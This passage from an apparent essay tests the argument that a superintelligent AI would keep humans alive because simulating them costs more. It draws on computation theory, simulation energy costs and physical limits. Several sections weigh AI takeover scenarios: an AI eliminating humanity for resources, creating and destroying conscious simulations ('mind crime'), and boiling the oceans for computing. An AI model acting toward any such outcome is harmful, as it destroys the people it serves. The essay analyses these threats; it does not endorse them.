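Later papers extended the result. *Efficient simulation of sparse Markovian quantum dynamics* (2016) proves a similar limit for systems that interact with their surroundings, as all living things do. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (2023) argues that quantum computers can't avoid the limit in general by doing many operations at once.

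Some systems do have shortcuts. Atia and Aharonov (2016), in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements*, found one for a system based on Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers. They found others for systems in which the order of the interactions makes no difference, and for particles such as electrons when they don't interact with one another. Gu, Somma and Şahinoğlu (2021), in *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution*, added systems of spins (which behave like tiny magnets) that stay the same when any two spins swap places. They also found smaller savings for certain other spin systems at low energies.

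The exceptions resemble rule 90, where one can work out the influence of each starting cell separately and add up the results. Electrons that don't interact with one another are easy to fast-forward for much the same reason. The atoms in a brain are warm, crowded and constantly interacting, so none of the known exceptions obviously covers them, but nobody has proved that brains are not an exception. Berry and colleagues assume that the computer learns about the Hamiltonian only by looking up entries in the table, and they say that individual systems may have a structure that allows faster methods. Atia and Aharonov rule out a general method of exponential fast-forwarding for physically realisable systems without that assumption, but they rely on the widely held conjecture that quantum computers can't quickly solve every problem that needs only a modest amount of memory. Gu and colleagues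 point out that for a single fixed system, one can in principle solve the Hamiltonian completely and then jump to any time. For n two-state particles, however, the table has 2ⁿ rows, so this is infeasible for anything as large as a cell.

The theorem gives premise 3 only limited support because, like irreducibility, it sets a minimum number of operations but not the resources each one takes. Berry and colleagues also give a method in which the number of operations grows only slightly faster than linearly with the simulated time, so a quantum computer would avoid the exponential growth that makes exact simulation hopeless on an ordinary one. Whether it could simulate a forest with fewer resources than the forest itself uses to grow would then depend on the hardware.

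### A computer inside the world it predicts

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, has proved limits that hold for computers of any speed. In an early paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, he concluded that nobody can build a computer guaranteed to be "processing information faster than the universe does". His proof depends on a very particular kind of question, though the conclusion sounds like premise 3.

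*Physical limits of inference*, a later paper by Wolpert (2007), gives a simple case. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe has to display "yes" or "no" at noon to answer a question about the world at one o'clock. Let H be the set of all states the world could be in at one o'clock if the display showed "yes" at noon. The question is whether the world at one o'clock will be outside H. If the computer displays "yes", the world will be inside H, so the right answer was "no". If it displays "no", the world will be outside H, so the right answer was "yes". A faster computer would also fail, as would one whose programmer had loaded the right answer in advance.

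The computer can't answer the question because it is indirectly about the computer's own display. Wolpert proves that every device has some question of this sort that it can't answer, but also that for any single question there is a possible device that answers it. The theorem doesn't prevent an AI from predicting what a meadow will look like next spring.

People who read the AI's predictions are harder to predict. Someone determined to do the opposite of whatever the AI announces will always prove it wrong. The AI could avoid this by keeping its prediction private. Even a published prediction can still be right, and Wolpert notes that control theory already deals with predictions that affect what they predict. A traffic forecast, for instance, can account for drivers who will read it and change their route.

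The theorem also gives an AI no reason to prefer keeping humans alive as a source of data over simulating them, because both approaches face the same limit. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that observation, prediction, memory and control share the same mathematical structure. The proof that no device can predict everything therefore also shows that no device can observe everything without error.

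In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) proves that it is mathematically possible for a computer to simulate the whole universe, including itself, if the universe moves in discrete steps by computable laws and the computer has expandable memory. He doesn't claim that ours is such a universe. The computer always finishes simulating a given moment only after that moment has passed. If it finished in time, its output would be part of the state it had to describe, so the output would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on forever. An AI that simulates only the Earth, on a computer somewhere else, avoids this problem because it can leave that computer out of the description.

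### What simulations cost today

The living thing that takes the least computation to simulate is probably JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to a nearly minimal set of genes, 452 of which code for proteins. In March 2026, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues published a simulation of its entire life cycle of about 100 minutes, from DNA copying to cell division, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. The simulation tracks where things are in the cell as well as how much of each there is. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) describes its resolution as nanoscale.

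According to QCB, the University of Illinois centre for quantitative cell biology, each run took four to six days on two high-performance graphics processors. That is 60 to 90 seconds of computing per simulated second. If the two processors together draw about 700 watts, each simulated second takes about 50,000 joules. Even *E. coli*, a larger bacterium than the simulated one, runs on something like a trillionth of a watt, so the simulation uses more than 10¹⁶ times as much energy as the real cell. The simulation doesn't include every interaction between molecules, let alone every atom.

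An older simulation of another small bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, ran much faster because it contained much less detail. It divided the cell's machinery into 28 modules, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and solved each separately in one-second steps. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one cell division took 10 hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide.

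Simulations closer to atomic detail have not got nearly as far. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, showed how to build a molecular dynamics model of the whole JCVI-syn3A cell, but with small groups of atoms merged into single beads. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a more recent model of this kind, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. To keep the computation manageable, this model is only about half as wide as the real cell, so it has about an eighth of the volume.

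The fastest computers for simulating individual atoms are built only for that purpose. Anton 3, which D. E. Shaw Research described in 2021, can simulate roughly 100 microseconds per day for a system of about a million atoms. At that speed, one simulated second takes about 27 years. The bacterium JCVI-syn3A is about 400 nanometres across, and a ball of water that size contains about three billion atoms. If three thousand of these machines could share the work perfectly, they would need about 160,000 years to simulate one 100-minute life cycle of the bacterium.

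Brain simulations are much larger but leave out much more. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million nerve cells and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. It represents each cell as a branching structure with electrical currents running through it, but leaves out the molecules that carry the currents. Simulating one second took about 32 seconds. Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full load, so simulating that second used about a billion joules. A living mouse's whole body uses less than one joule per second.

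These figures all favour premise 3, but by very different margins. The mouse cortex simulation used at least a billion times as much energy as a real mouse cortex, and the bacterium simulation more than 10¹⁶ times as much as a real bacterium. An atom-level brain simulation would use more than 10¹⁹ times as much as a real brain, even on hardware that reached Landauer's limit, which no present computer comes near. Much of the margin therefore comes from the level of detail, and estimates for a brain that count only the signals between nerve cells are far lower still. We also can't infer much from present hardware about what a superintelligence would build.

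### This humanity or one like it

A simulation of this humanity would have to start from its present state, so the AI would need to know where the atoms were, however much energy it had. Measuring every atom in a living brain would almost certainly destroy the brain, and a simulation based on even a nearly perfect measurement would soon diverge from what the real brain would have done.

Errors grow among the colliding molecules of a liquid as they do on Berry's billiard table, only much faster. If an error grows tenfold every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), which is roughly the right order of magnitude, then to follow the real atoms for one second the AI would need about a trillion digits for every atom. Under quantum mechanics, an atom can't have a position and a velocity that are both so exact.

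The simulated atoms would therefore diverge from the real ones almost at once, and the simulated people would eventually diverge too. Random molecular motion can determine whether a nerve cell close to firing does fire, and very small disturbances can determine which sperm reaches an egg. Before long, the children conceived in the simulation would differ from those conceived on Earth, and a generation later they would be voting, inventing things and starting wars. The simulation would produce a typical history rather than the particular history of this humanity. It would have the right statistics but different details, and would be a history that a humanity of the same kind could have had.

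As with the real billiard ball, an AI that wants to know the particular history would have to watch it even if computing required no resources. The energy figures therefore have little to do with Dekan's argument.

The computation needed for full detail matters more if a typical history is enough for the AI, but in that case the AI may not need so much detail. Nobody can follow the exact motion of every atom in a real brain for even a second, so an exact simulation from imperfect data soon matches the real brain no better than a simulation with random molecular motion of the right kind. A critic can therefore ask why an AI would simulate every atom. It would have to do so only if human behaviour depended on atoms in a way that no simpler model could imitate, and the errors in the starting data don't show that. The defender of premise 3 can rely on chaos or on the computation that full detail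 requires, but each supports a different claim about what the AI seeks.

Unlike humanity's real history, a simulation can also be run more than once. The Illinois team ran its simulated bacterium 50 times and could see which events happened in every run and which varied by chance. An AI that wanted to know whether the Industrial Revolution was likely or depended on a few lucky accidents would learn more from a thousand typical simulated histories than from the real one.

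The simulated bacterium shows that a simulation may depend on real organisms. Its makers used images of real cells to constrain its growth and checked the results against experiments. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* similarly expected an AI to check simulated humans against real ones. But the researchers needed only some bacteria in a laboratory, not every bacterium of that kind living undisturbed, and an AI checking a simulation of humanity might likewise need only a small sample of people.

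### People inside the simulation

If a full-detail simulation of people would itself contain people, the argument's contrast between an AI that keeps humans and one that simulates them is less clear than it looks.

Marius Krumm and Markus Müller's *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023) proposes a property called computational sourcehood. A process has it if, in typical cases, anyone who predicts the process successfully must build an almost exact representation of its relevant features, however long they take. The process is then the source of its own behaviour, because predicting it in effect requires reproducing it. Ordinary irreducibility, by contrast, concerns only the amount of work a prediction takes. Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes have computational sourcehood, but they don't fully define it. One difficulty is saying when one computation really contains another, since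 a sufficiently elaborate translation can make almost any computation look like a copy of any other.

If people have this property, an AI that could reliably predict a person in every situation would contain something very like that person. How much detail it would need depends on which features of the person count as relevant. These might be the signals between nerve cells, in which case the AI could leave out most of the atoms and still contain a person.

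Philosophers disagree about whether such a representation would be conscious. Many think that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of, and that an exact simulation of a brain would therefore have experiences. Others agree with John Searle, who argued that simulating a brain doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. No simulation so far has come close to testing this, and it is hard to see what test would settle it, since the simulated person would claim to be conscious in either case.

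Iain M. Banks calls the moral difficulty the "simming problem" in his novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. In the passage Dekan quotes, the difficulty arises only when cruder methods have failed and the simulators have to model individuals in enough detail to get useful answers. An AI that needed only population statistics might never create anyone. The simming problem therefore arises in just the cases premise 3 depends on, where only a very detailed simulation is enough.

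For an AI that cares only about information, simulated people would be more convenient to study than real ones, because the AI could pause them, change one thing and run them again. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine might create enormous numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, study how they react to different stimuli, and destroy them when it can learn nothing more from them. He called this "mind crime", and the motive in his example is the same desire for knowledge that Dekan expects to protect humans.

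People on Earth would gain nothing from the survival of their copies. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* pointed out that survival in simulations would still mean that most people die, and could involve large-scale suffering.

An AI with moral scruples might well prefer the real world to a simulation. Real human brains already exist, run on 20 watts each, and don't require the AI to decide when to switch them off. But those scruples would give it a reason not to kill humans even if simulating them took no resources.

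## Faster computation from the same matter

A critic of premise 3 can accept every figure for an atom-by-atom simulation and still deny that living things are the most efficient source of what an AI could learn from them. Bodies and ecosystems did not evolve to compute. Most of a person's matter supports, moves and feeds the body, and most of a forest is wood and water. An AI that rebuilt the same atoms as computers might simulate the important steps of human life faster, using less energy and with material left over.

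### Steps, seconds, joules and kilograms

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps but doesn't fix the time, energy or matter that each one takes. Zwirn and Delahaye compare methods by their number of steps because a modern computer finishes the same program sooner than an older one. According to Zenil and colleagues, the only way to simulate an irreducible process faster than it happens is to perform every step at a higher speed, for instance on a faster computer.

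"Cheapest" in premise 3 could therefore mean the fewest steps, the least time, the least energy or the least matter. Running rule 30 for a million steps takes about a trillion cell updates. A person working out one cell per second with a pencil would need about 32,000 years. At 100 watts, the power of a resting human body, that would use about 10¹⁴ joules. A laptop takes the same number of steps, but it can finish in about a minute on a couple of thousand joules, and it weighs much less than a person.

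Extra matter saves time only up to a point. Each cell depends only on the row above, so a machine with two million processors could update a whole row at once. At a billion rows per second, it would finish in a thousandth of a second. Another two million processors would hardly help, because no row can start until the previous one is complete. Irreducibility limits a superintelligence in this way however much matter it has, but it limits humans equally, and they go through their own steps far more slowly.

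The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disputes the claim that AIs can't greatly outperform people because the same theorems limit both. Complexity theory deliberately leaves out constant factors, so two machines subject to the same limit can differ enormously in practice. Gwern is replying to the technologist Ramez Naam, who noted that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to model. The work of modeling a molecule grows much faster than the molecule's size, so extra computing power helps little. For an irreducible system of fixed size, by contrast, the work grows only in proportion to the simulated time, so a machine a thousand times faster can simulate a period a thousand times longer in the same running time.

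### A brain counted in signals

How much an AI would save depends on what it has to simulate. A functional simulation reproduces how the parts of a system interact, such as the signals between nerve cells, but omits the underlying physics. Carlsmith (2020) estimated what this might require in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than thirty experts.

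Carlsmith's simplest calculation counts the signals passing through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives between one signal every ten seconds and one every second. One arithmetic operation per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Allowing up to a hundred operations per signal, to cover learning and the finer behaviour of synapses, raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷. Calculating when each of 10¹¹ nerve cells fires takes a similar number of operations per second, depending on the model. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ are needed.

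The living brain uses about 20 watts. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, performs up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. The table compares the power this chip would need with Landauer's minimum at room temperature, assuming each operation erases 1,000 bits, roughly one for every logic gate in a small multiplication circuit.

| Operations per second needed | Power at the B200's efficiency | Power at Landauer's minimum |
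|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 watts | 0.00003 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 440 watts | 0.003 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 44,000 watts | 0.3 watts |
| 10²¹ | 440 million watts | 3,000 watts |

If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain is about twenty times as efficient as the chip. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range the chip is more efficient, and at 10¹⁷ the brain is about 2,000 times as efficient. The chip can do about four times as many operations with four-bit numbers, which may be precise enough for some parts of a brain model, and newer chips narrow the gap further. A machine at Landauer's minimum would use less power than the brain until the requirement reached about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each operation erased only one bit, that limit would rise to about 7 × 10²¹, and a reversible computer could in principle exceed it.

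Simulating a brain takes memory and data transfer as well as arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, and he warns that these are often the real bottleneck. One researcher who ran a large brain simulation had no room to store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the connections at every step. At one byte per synapse, a human brain needs 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has about 0.19 terabytes of fast memory, so it would take 500 to 5,000 chips to hold a brain whose arithmetic a single chip could do. With their servers, they would weigh many tonnes. A brain is therefore far lighter than the present hardware needed to simulate it, and probably uses less energy too. The laws of nature don't require either advantage. At one bit per atom,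 1,000 terabytes would fit into less than a microgram.

The 20-watt figure also understates the power needed to run a brain, because a brain can't survive without a body. A resting adult uses about 100 watts from food. Crops typically store less than 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so each person needs at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that sunlight into electricity would yield 2,000 watts. An AI could therefore use up to 2,000 watts to simulate each person before growing food for a real person became the better use of the land.

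### Whether signals are enough

All these comparisons assume that functional detail is sufficient, and Carlsmith lists several reasons his range could be too low. His calculation counts operations only when a signal arrives. Updating every synapse once a millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, even with one operation per update. Some nerve cells in owls respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in the timing of sounds. Researchers trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single nerve cell, and it needed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, or 10²¹ for 10¹¹ cells. The network may use far more operations than necessary, but if it doesn't, the brain is more energy-efficient than even a machine that erases 1,000 bits per operation at Landauer's minimum.

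Another difficulty for the critic is that Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain can do, such as recognise faces or write an essay. An AI that wanted to learn about people would also need to imitate their mistakes, moods and slow changes of character. A program could match a student's score in every exam without predicting which questions she would get wrong, or whom she would marry. Carlsmith's main method models the brain's mechanisms, but only in enough detail to preserve performance at tasks. Imitating a particular person might take much more detail, or only a little more, and nobody has tested which.

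Functional simulation helps less with ecosystems than with brains. A nerve cell affects the rest of the brain mainly through brief signals, so a model can ignore most of its chemistry. But a soil bacterium affects its surroundings through the chemicals it absorbs, breaks down and releases. By the rough estimate given earlier, simulating the minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3A takes about 50,000 joules per simulated second. The Earth has on the order of 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, so simulating them all separately in real time would take about 5 × 10³⁴ watts, more than a hundred million times the Sun's output. The B200 uses about 150,000 times as much energy per operation as Landauer's minimum in the table. Even an AI that computed at that minimum would need the output of nearly a thousand Suns.

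An AI could avoid most of this by treating a billion bacteria as one population with an average behaviour, if it could learn what it wanted to know from averages. Without such simplifications, premise 3 seems much more likely to hold for a meadow than for a parliament.

### A million times faster

Machines have a larger advantage over brains in speed than in energy. A nerve cell rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while transistors in ordinary processors switch billions of times a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, while electrical signals between transistors travel at roughly half the speed of light. On either measure, the electronic parts are at least a million times faster.

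A functional simulation that used this whole advantage would get through a century of human life in 53 minutes. The energy per simulated second need not change, but the power would rise a millionfold. Simulating eight billion brains in real time, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each and on hardware at the minimum in the table, would take about 24 megawatts, the output of a small power station. At a million times the speed, it would take 24 million megawatts, a little more than humanity now uses for all purposes.

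Distance would also become a problem. In a brain, delaying a signal by a millisecond makes little difference. In a simulation running a million times faster, the equivalent delay would be a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. The hardware for one brain would therefore need to be compact, though simulated people who lived far apart could run on distant machines.

No current simulation comes close to these speeds. The simulation of a mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku ran 32 times slower than a living mouse's cortex, even though Fugaku's transistors are fast, because each processor had to do the work of many cells and exchange results with other processors. The speed of transistors shows how fast a purpose-built machine might run, but not how to build one.

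If such a machine is possible, an AI could simulate ten thousand centuries of typical histories in the time Earth takes to produce one year. But no hardware will compute the particular history of this humanity before it happens, so the defender can still rely on the argument from chaos.

### The physical limits

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that one kilogram of matter in one litre could compute under the known laws of physics. He started from a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Every logical operation involves such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶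 joules by E = mc², so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one proportionately slower, so the total stays the same. The matter could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

To reach this limit, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, at a temperature of over half a billion degrees. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require moving 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's total output, through a box the size of a laptop. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could manage only about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the natural forces between particles carried out the operations. If each of those operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give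 off more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reading a memory of 10²³ bits at 10¹² bits per second would also take thousands of years.

If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a kilogram of ordinary matter computing at Lloyd's rate could simulate 10²⁵ brains. But following every atom of a single brain takes about 10⁴¹ updates per second, each requiring many logical operations, so the same kilogram could not simulate even one brain this way in real time. The atoms in brain tissue already change state about as often as those in any other matter. Rebuilding the tissue as a computer increases the number of useful operations only if most of what its atoms now do is irrelevant to the information the AI seeks.

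Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, used more cautious figures. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler's outline of a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. The cube would need substantial cooling, because it would give off at least 3,000 watts, as much as an electric kettle, if each instruction erased 1,000 bits. Bostrom also cites Robert Bradbury's rough estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He mentions Lloyd's limit, but prefers estimates that rely only on known design principles. He considers these estimates lower bounds on what an advanced civilisation could do, and says nobody can be confident of any upper bound while physics lacks a complete theory.

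Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human history would take up to 10³⁶ operations. According to PBS's *Are we living in someone else's fantasy?*, this figure assumes 100 billion people, 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, and about 100 million bits per second of sensory input per person. If each person lives fifty years, however, simulating the brains alone takes about 10³⁷ operations. The difference hardly matters, because Bradbury's planet-sized computer could perform either number of operations in ten microseconds or less.

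Such figures are too far from a working design to show what resources an AI would need. If Bradbury's computer used 1,000 times Landauer's room-temperature minimum for each operation, it would give off about 3 × 10²⁴ watts. A ball the size of Jupiter would need a surface almost as hot as the Sun's to shed that much heat, and would be far too hot for the room-temperature minimum to apply. An AI would have to spread the machine out, run it more slowly or make it reversible.

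Bostrom's simulation also has to convince the people inside it, whereas an AI here would run a simulation to learn from it. When a simulated biologist looks through a microscope, the computer can show her any plausible bacterium, but an AI that wanted to discover how bacteria evolve would learn nothing from a picture it had made up. The 10³⁶ operations cover human minds and what reaches their senses, but leave out nearly everything an ecologist would want to study.

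### How few robots humanity would make

The defender can reply without claiming that living things are efficient. Musk said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that eliminating humanity would yield only a few extra robots. If he is right, an AI would give up little by keeping humans, however wasteful they are.

All living people together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. All living things weigh perhaps two trillion tonnes, or about 3 parts in 10 billion. The Earth's disc covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a sphere around the Sun with the radius of the Earth's orbit, so an AI that collected all the sunlight that misses the Earth would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Musk also expects computing to move off the planet. Earlier in the same interview, he described factories on the Moon, where the soil is about 20% silicon, that would make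 solar-powered AI satellites and shoot them into deep space.

But humans use far more than the matter in their own bodies. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres and receive an average of roughly 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight. Solar panels on all that land could generate about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a hundred times humanity's present energy use. That would be an enormous gain for an AI whose factories were all still on Earth, though a negligible one for an AI that could use the Sun's entire output. An AI would presumably be confined to Earth before it could build anything on the scale Musk describes. His argument is therefore strongest after the period when humans would most need protection, unless the AI was willing to grow more slowly at first for the sake of what it could learn later.

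An AI that kept the biosphere could mine the Earth's crust in places but could not take the planet apart, because life needs its gravity and atmosphere. The Earth has about half the total mass of the four rocky planets. The solar system has plenty of other matter, but most of it is hydrogen and helium in the Sun and the giant planets, and those elements are less useful for making chips.

Heat also limits computation. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the book's picture of a superintelligence that boils the oceans by using them as coolant and builds computers the size of stars. Yudkowsky and Soares call the particular technologies speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics.

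The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates as much back into space. If machines on the ground added 1% to that, or about sixty times humanity's present energy use, the surface would probably warm by about two degrees. If the AI instead gave up the oceans and let the surface reach 100 °C, the planet could radiate roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ watts beyond the sunlight it absorbs, ignoring the effects of the atmosphere. An AI that wanted to keep the living world much as it is would therefore be limited to a few thousandths of the computing power it could otherwise run on Earth. It could put the rest in space, where the Earth's climate would not limit it.

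Musk is probably right that once an AI has spread through the solar system, keeping humanity would take very little of its resources, but the AI would still need some reason to do so. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is a tiny share of the Sun's output, yet at 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain and the minimum energy in the table, it could power functional simulations of about 6 × 10¹⁹ brains, or seven billion times the present population. By leaving the Earth alone, the AI would give up a great deal of information if it could learn something new from each of those simulated populations, but almost none if it had learned all it could from the first thousand.

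## When a simplified model is enough

Even if a forest or a city has no shortcut at the level of atoms, a critic can reply that almost nobody asks about atoms. The steps that can't be skipped may only produce details that don't affect the answer. This reply works only if a coarse-grained model, which merges many detailed states into one and follows only the merged states, gives correct answers to questions worth asking. Physicists have tested this exactly on cellular automata. The newest weather models are a test of it on a system that Dekan cites as having no shortcut.

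### Merging cells

Merging states is useful only if the merged states follow a rule of their own, and for automata this can be tested exactly. The test compares two results from the same starting row. The first comes from running the automaton for N steps and then merging the cells in blocks of N. The second comes from merging the starting row in the same way and then running a simpler rule on the merged cells for one step. If the two results agree for every possible starting row, the simpler rule is a coarse-grained model of the original. In symbols, P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)), where a is the starting row, f the original rule, P the merging and g the simpler rule.

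In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simplified models of all 256 elementary rules. One of their examples is rule 146, under which a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The pattern looks random, and the rule may be irreducible. They merged the cells in threes and coloured a merged cell black only if all three of its cells were black.

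Checking the possible patterns shows why this works. Three neighbouring cells can all be black only if those three and the next cell on each side were black one step earlier. For those five to be black, seven must have been black the step before, and nine the step before that. Those nine cells are the merged cell and its two merged neighbours. So after three steps a merged cell is black if it and both its neighbours were black, and white otherwise. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, and it has a perfect shortcut. A merged cell is black after t merged steps exactly when it and the t merged cells on each side were all black at the start.

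But the merged model leaves out nearly everything. A merged cell can be black after five merged steps only if 33 neighbouring cells in the starting row were black, and in a random row the chance of that is one in 8.6 billion. The model therefore predicts that almost every merged cell will be white after fifteen steps of rule 146. That prediction is right, but rule 146 keeps producing random-looking patterns that the model can't show.

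Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained models for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The sixteen failures were rules 30 (the subject of Wolfram's prizes), 45, 106 and 154, and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) reports an exhaustive search for elementary rules that could serve as models of the 256, using blocks of up to seven cells. It found none for the same sixteen. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed only because they lacked the computing power for larger blocks. They give evidence that nearly every automaton has a coarse-grained model at a large enough scale, but in part of that evidence they count models that predict nothing of interest.

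Rule 110, the only elementary rule that anyone has proved universal, shows how little such a model can contain. Under this rule, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore merged cells in groups of five and coloured a merged cell black only if it contained that sequence. From the first merged step onwards, every merged cell is white. The model passes the test, but it predicts only that a sequence the rule cannot produce will not appear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld describe this prediction with the words "however trivial". Their other models of rule 110 leave out almost nothing. With blocks of six cells, they could treat only two of the 64 possible blocks as the same.

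An irreducible system can have a predictable part that is less trivial. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. Nobody can expect a general shortcut for the letters, but anyone who cares only about the digits can ignore them. Merging cells can also preserve what people would want to know. In rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic, each black cell is a car that moves forward if the next cell is empty. Merging the cells in pairs and recording only the number of cars in each pair is enough to follow the traffic jams, although rule 184 is fairly simple to begin with.

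These results show that some things about an irreducible system can be predicted without running it. They don't establish whether the predictable part of a human society is more like the digits and the traffic jams, or more like the sequence that rule 110 never produces.

### Gases and random samples

A gas is the everyday example of successful merging. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, point out that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, gives the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses this example to argue that Wolfram's message about irreducibility is misleading. Sornette thinks irreducibility reflects our failure to find the right variables.

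Theorems about universal machines show that some questions take long computations whatever variables one chooses. The gas law works for a reason that may not apply to people. When N parts behave almost independently, their random deviations largely cancel, and the relative error of the total is about 1/√N. For 10²⁵ molecules, that is about three parts in ten trillion. People copy, obey and argue with one another, so their deviations can add up.

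Random sampling may help where averages don't. Nobody can predict the eddies inside a real jet engine, but an engineer can simulate the engine with realistic random disturbances. If a design fails in one run out of n, n runs have about a 63% chance of including a failure, and 3n runs about 95%. The engineer learns how the design fails and how often, which is what she needs to improve it.

A defender can rightly object that the details she replaced with random ones might have changed everything that followed. Her samples therefore show only typical histories, not what one particular engine will do on a given day, but typical histories may be all that an AI wants. To sample them, the AI would still need to get the right statistics for the random disturbances from somewhere.

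### Weather

Physics-based weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, rather than simulating every molecule, and solve equations for the air in each block in short time steps. Since about 2022, learned models have competed with them. Researchers train these neural networks on about forty years of reconstructed past weather, and many advance the forecast 6 to 24 hours in a single step. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based ones.

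A learned model can produce a weather forecast in minutes on one graphics processor. If a ten-day forecast takes ten minutes at 700 watts, it uses about 400,000 joules. Over the same ten days, the Earth's winds lose roughly 10²¹ joules to friction. The model still has to take a step for each day, so it isn't a shortcut in the formal sense, which ignores constant factors. But premise 3 is about resources, and when a forecast is enough, the simplified model uses less than a thousand-trillionth of the energy the winds lose.

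The forecasts are also good, though researchers have disagreed about extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared single forecasts and found that the leading European physics-based model did better than AI models. They tested thousands of record-breaking hot, cold and windy events, according to Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. The finding seemed to support Dekan's point that coarse models fail on rare events.

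Two preprints from October 2026 weaken that conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking depends on the scoring. The physics-based model tends to win if the scoring counts only the occasions when a record fell, because it predicts extremes more often. It also raises more false alarms, which this scoring ignores. The learned models mostly err by missing records, because their training rewards them for forecasting the average of all likely outcomes, which is seldom extreme.

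In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing models that each produce a set of possible forecasts. They tested forecasts of temperatures over land throughout 2022, and counted a record when a place exceeded its 1979–2017 maximum for the month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set. For WeatherNext 2, a learned model, the figure was 9% to 17%. The physics-based misses were partly due to the narrow range of the forecasts, since a routine statistical correction reduced them to between 9% and 16%. The corrected forecasts still scored worse than the learned ones on overall measures of skill at extremes.

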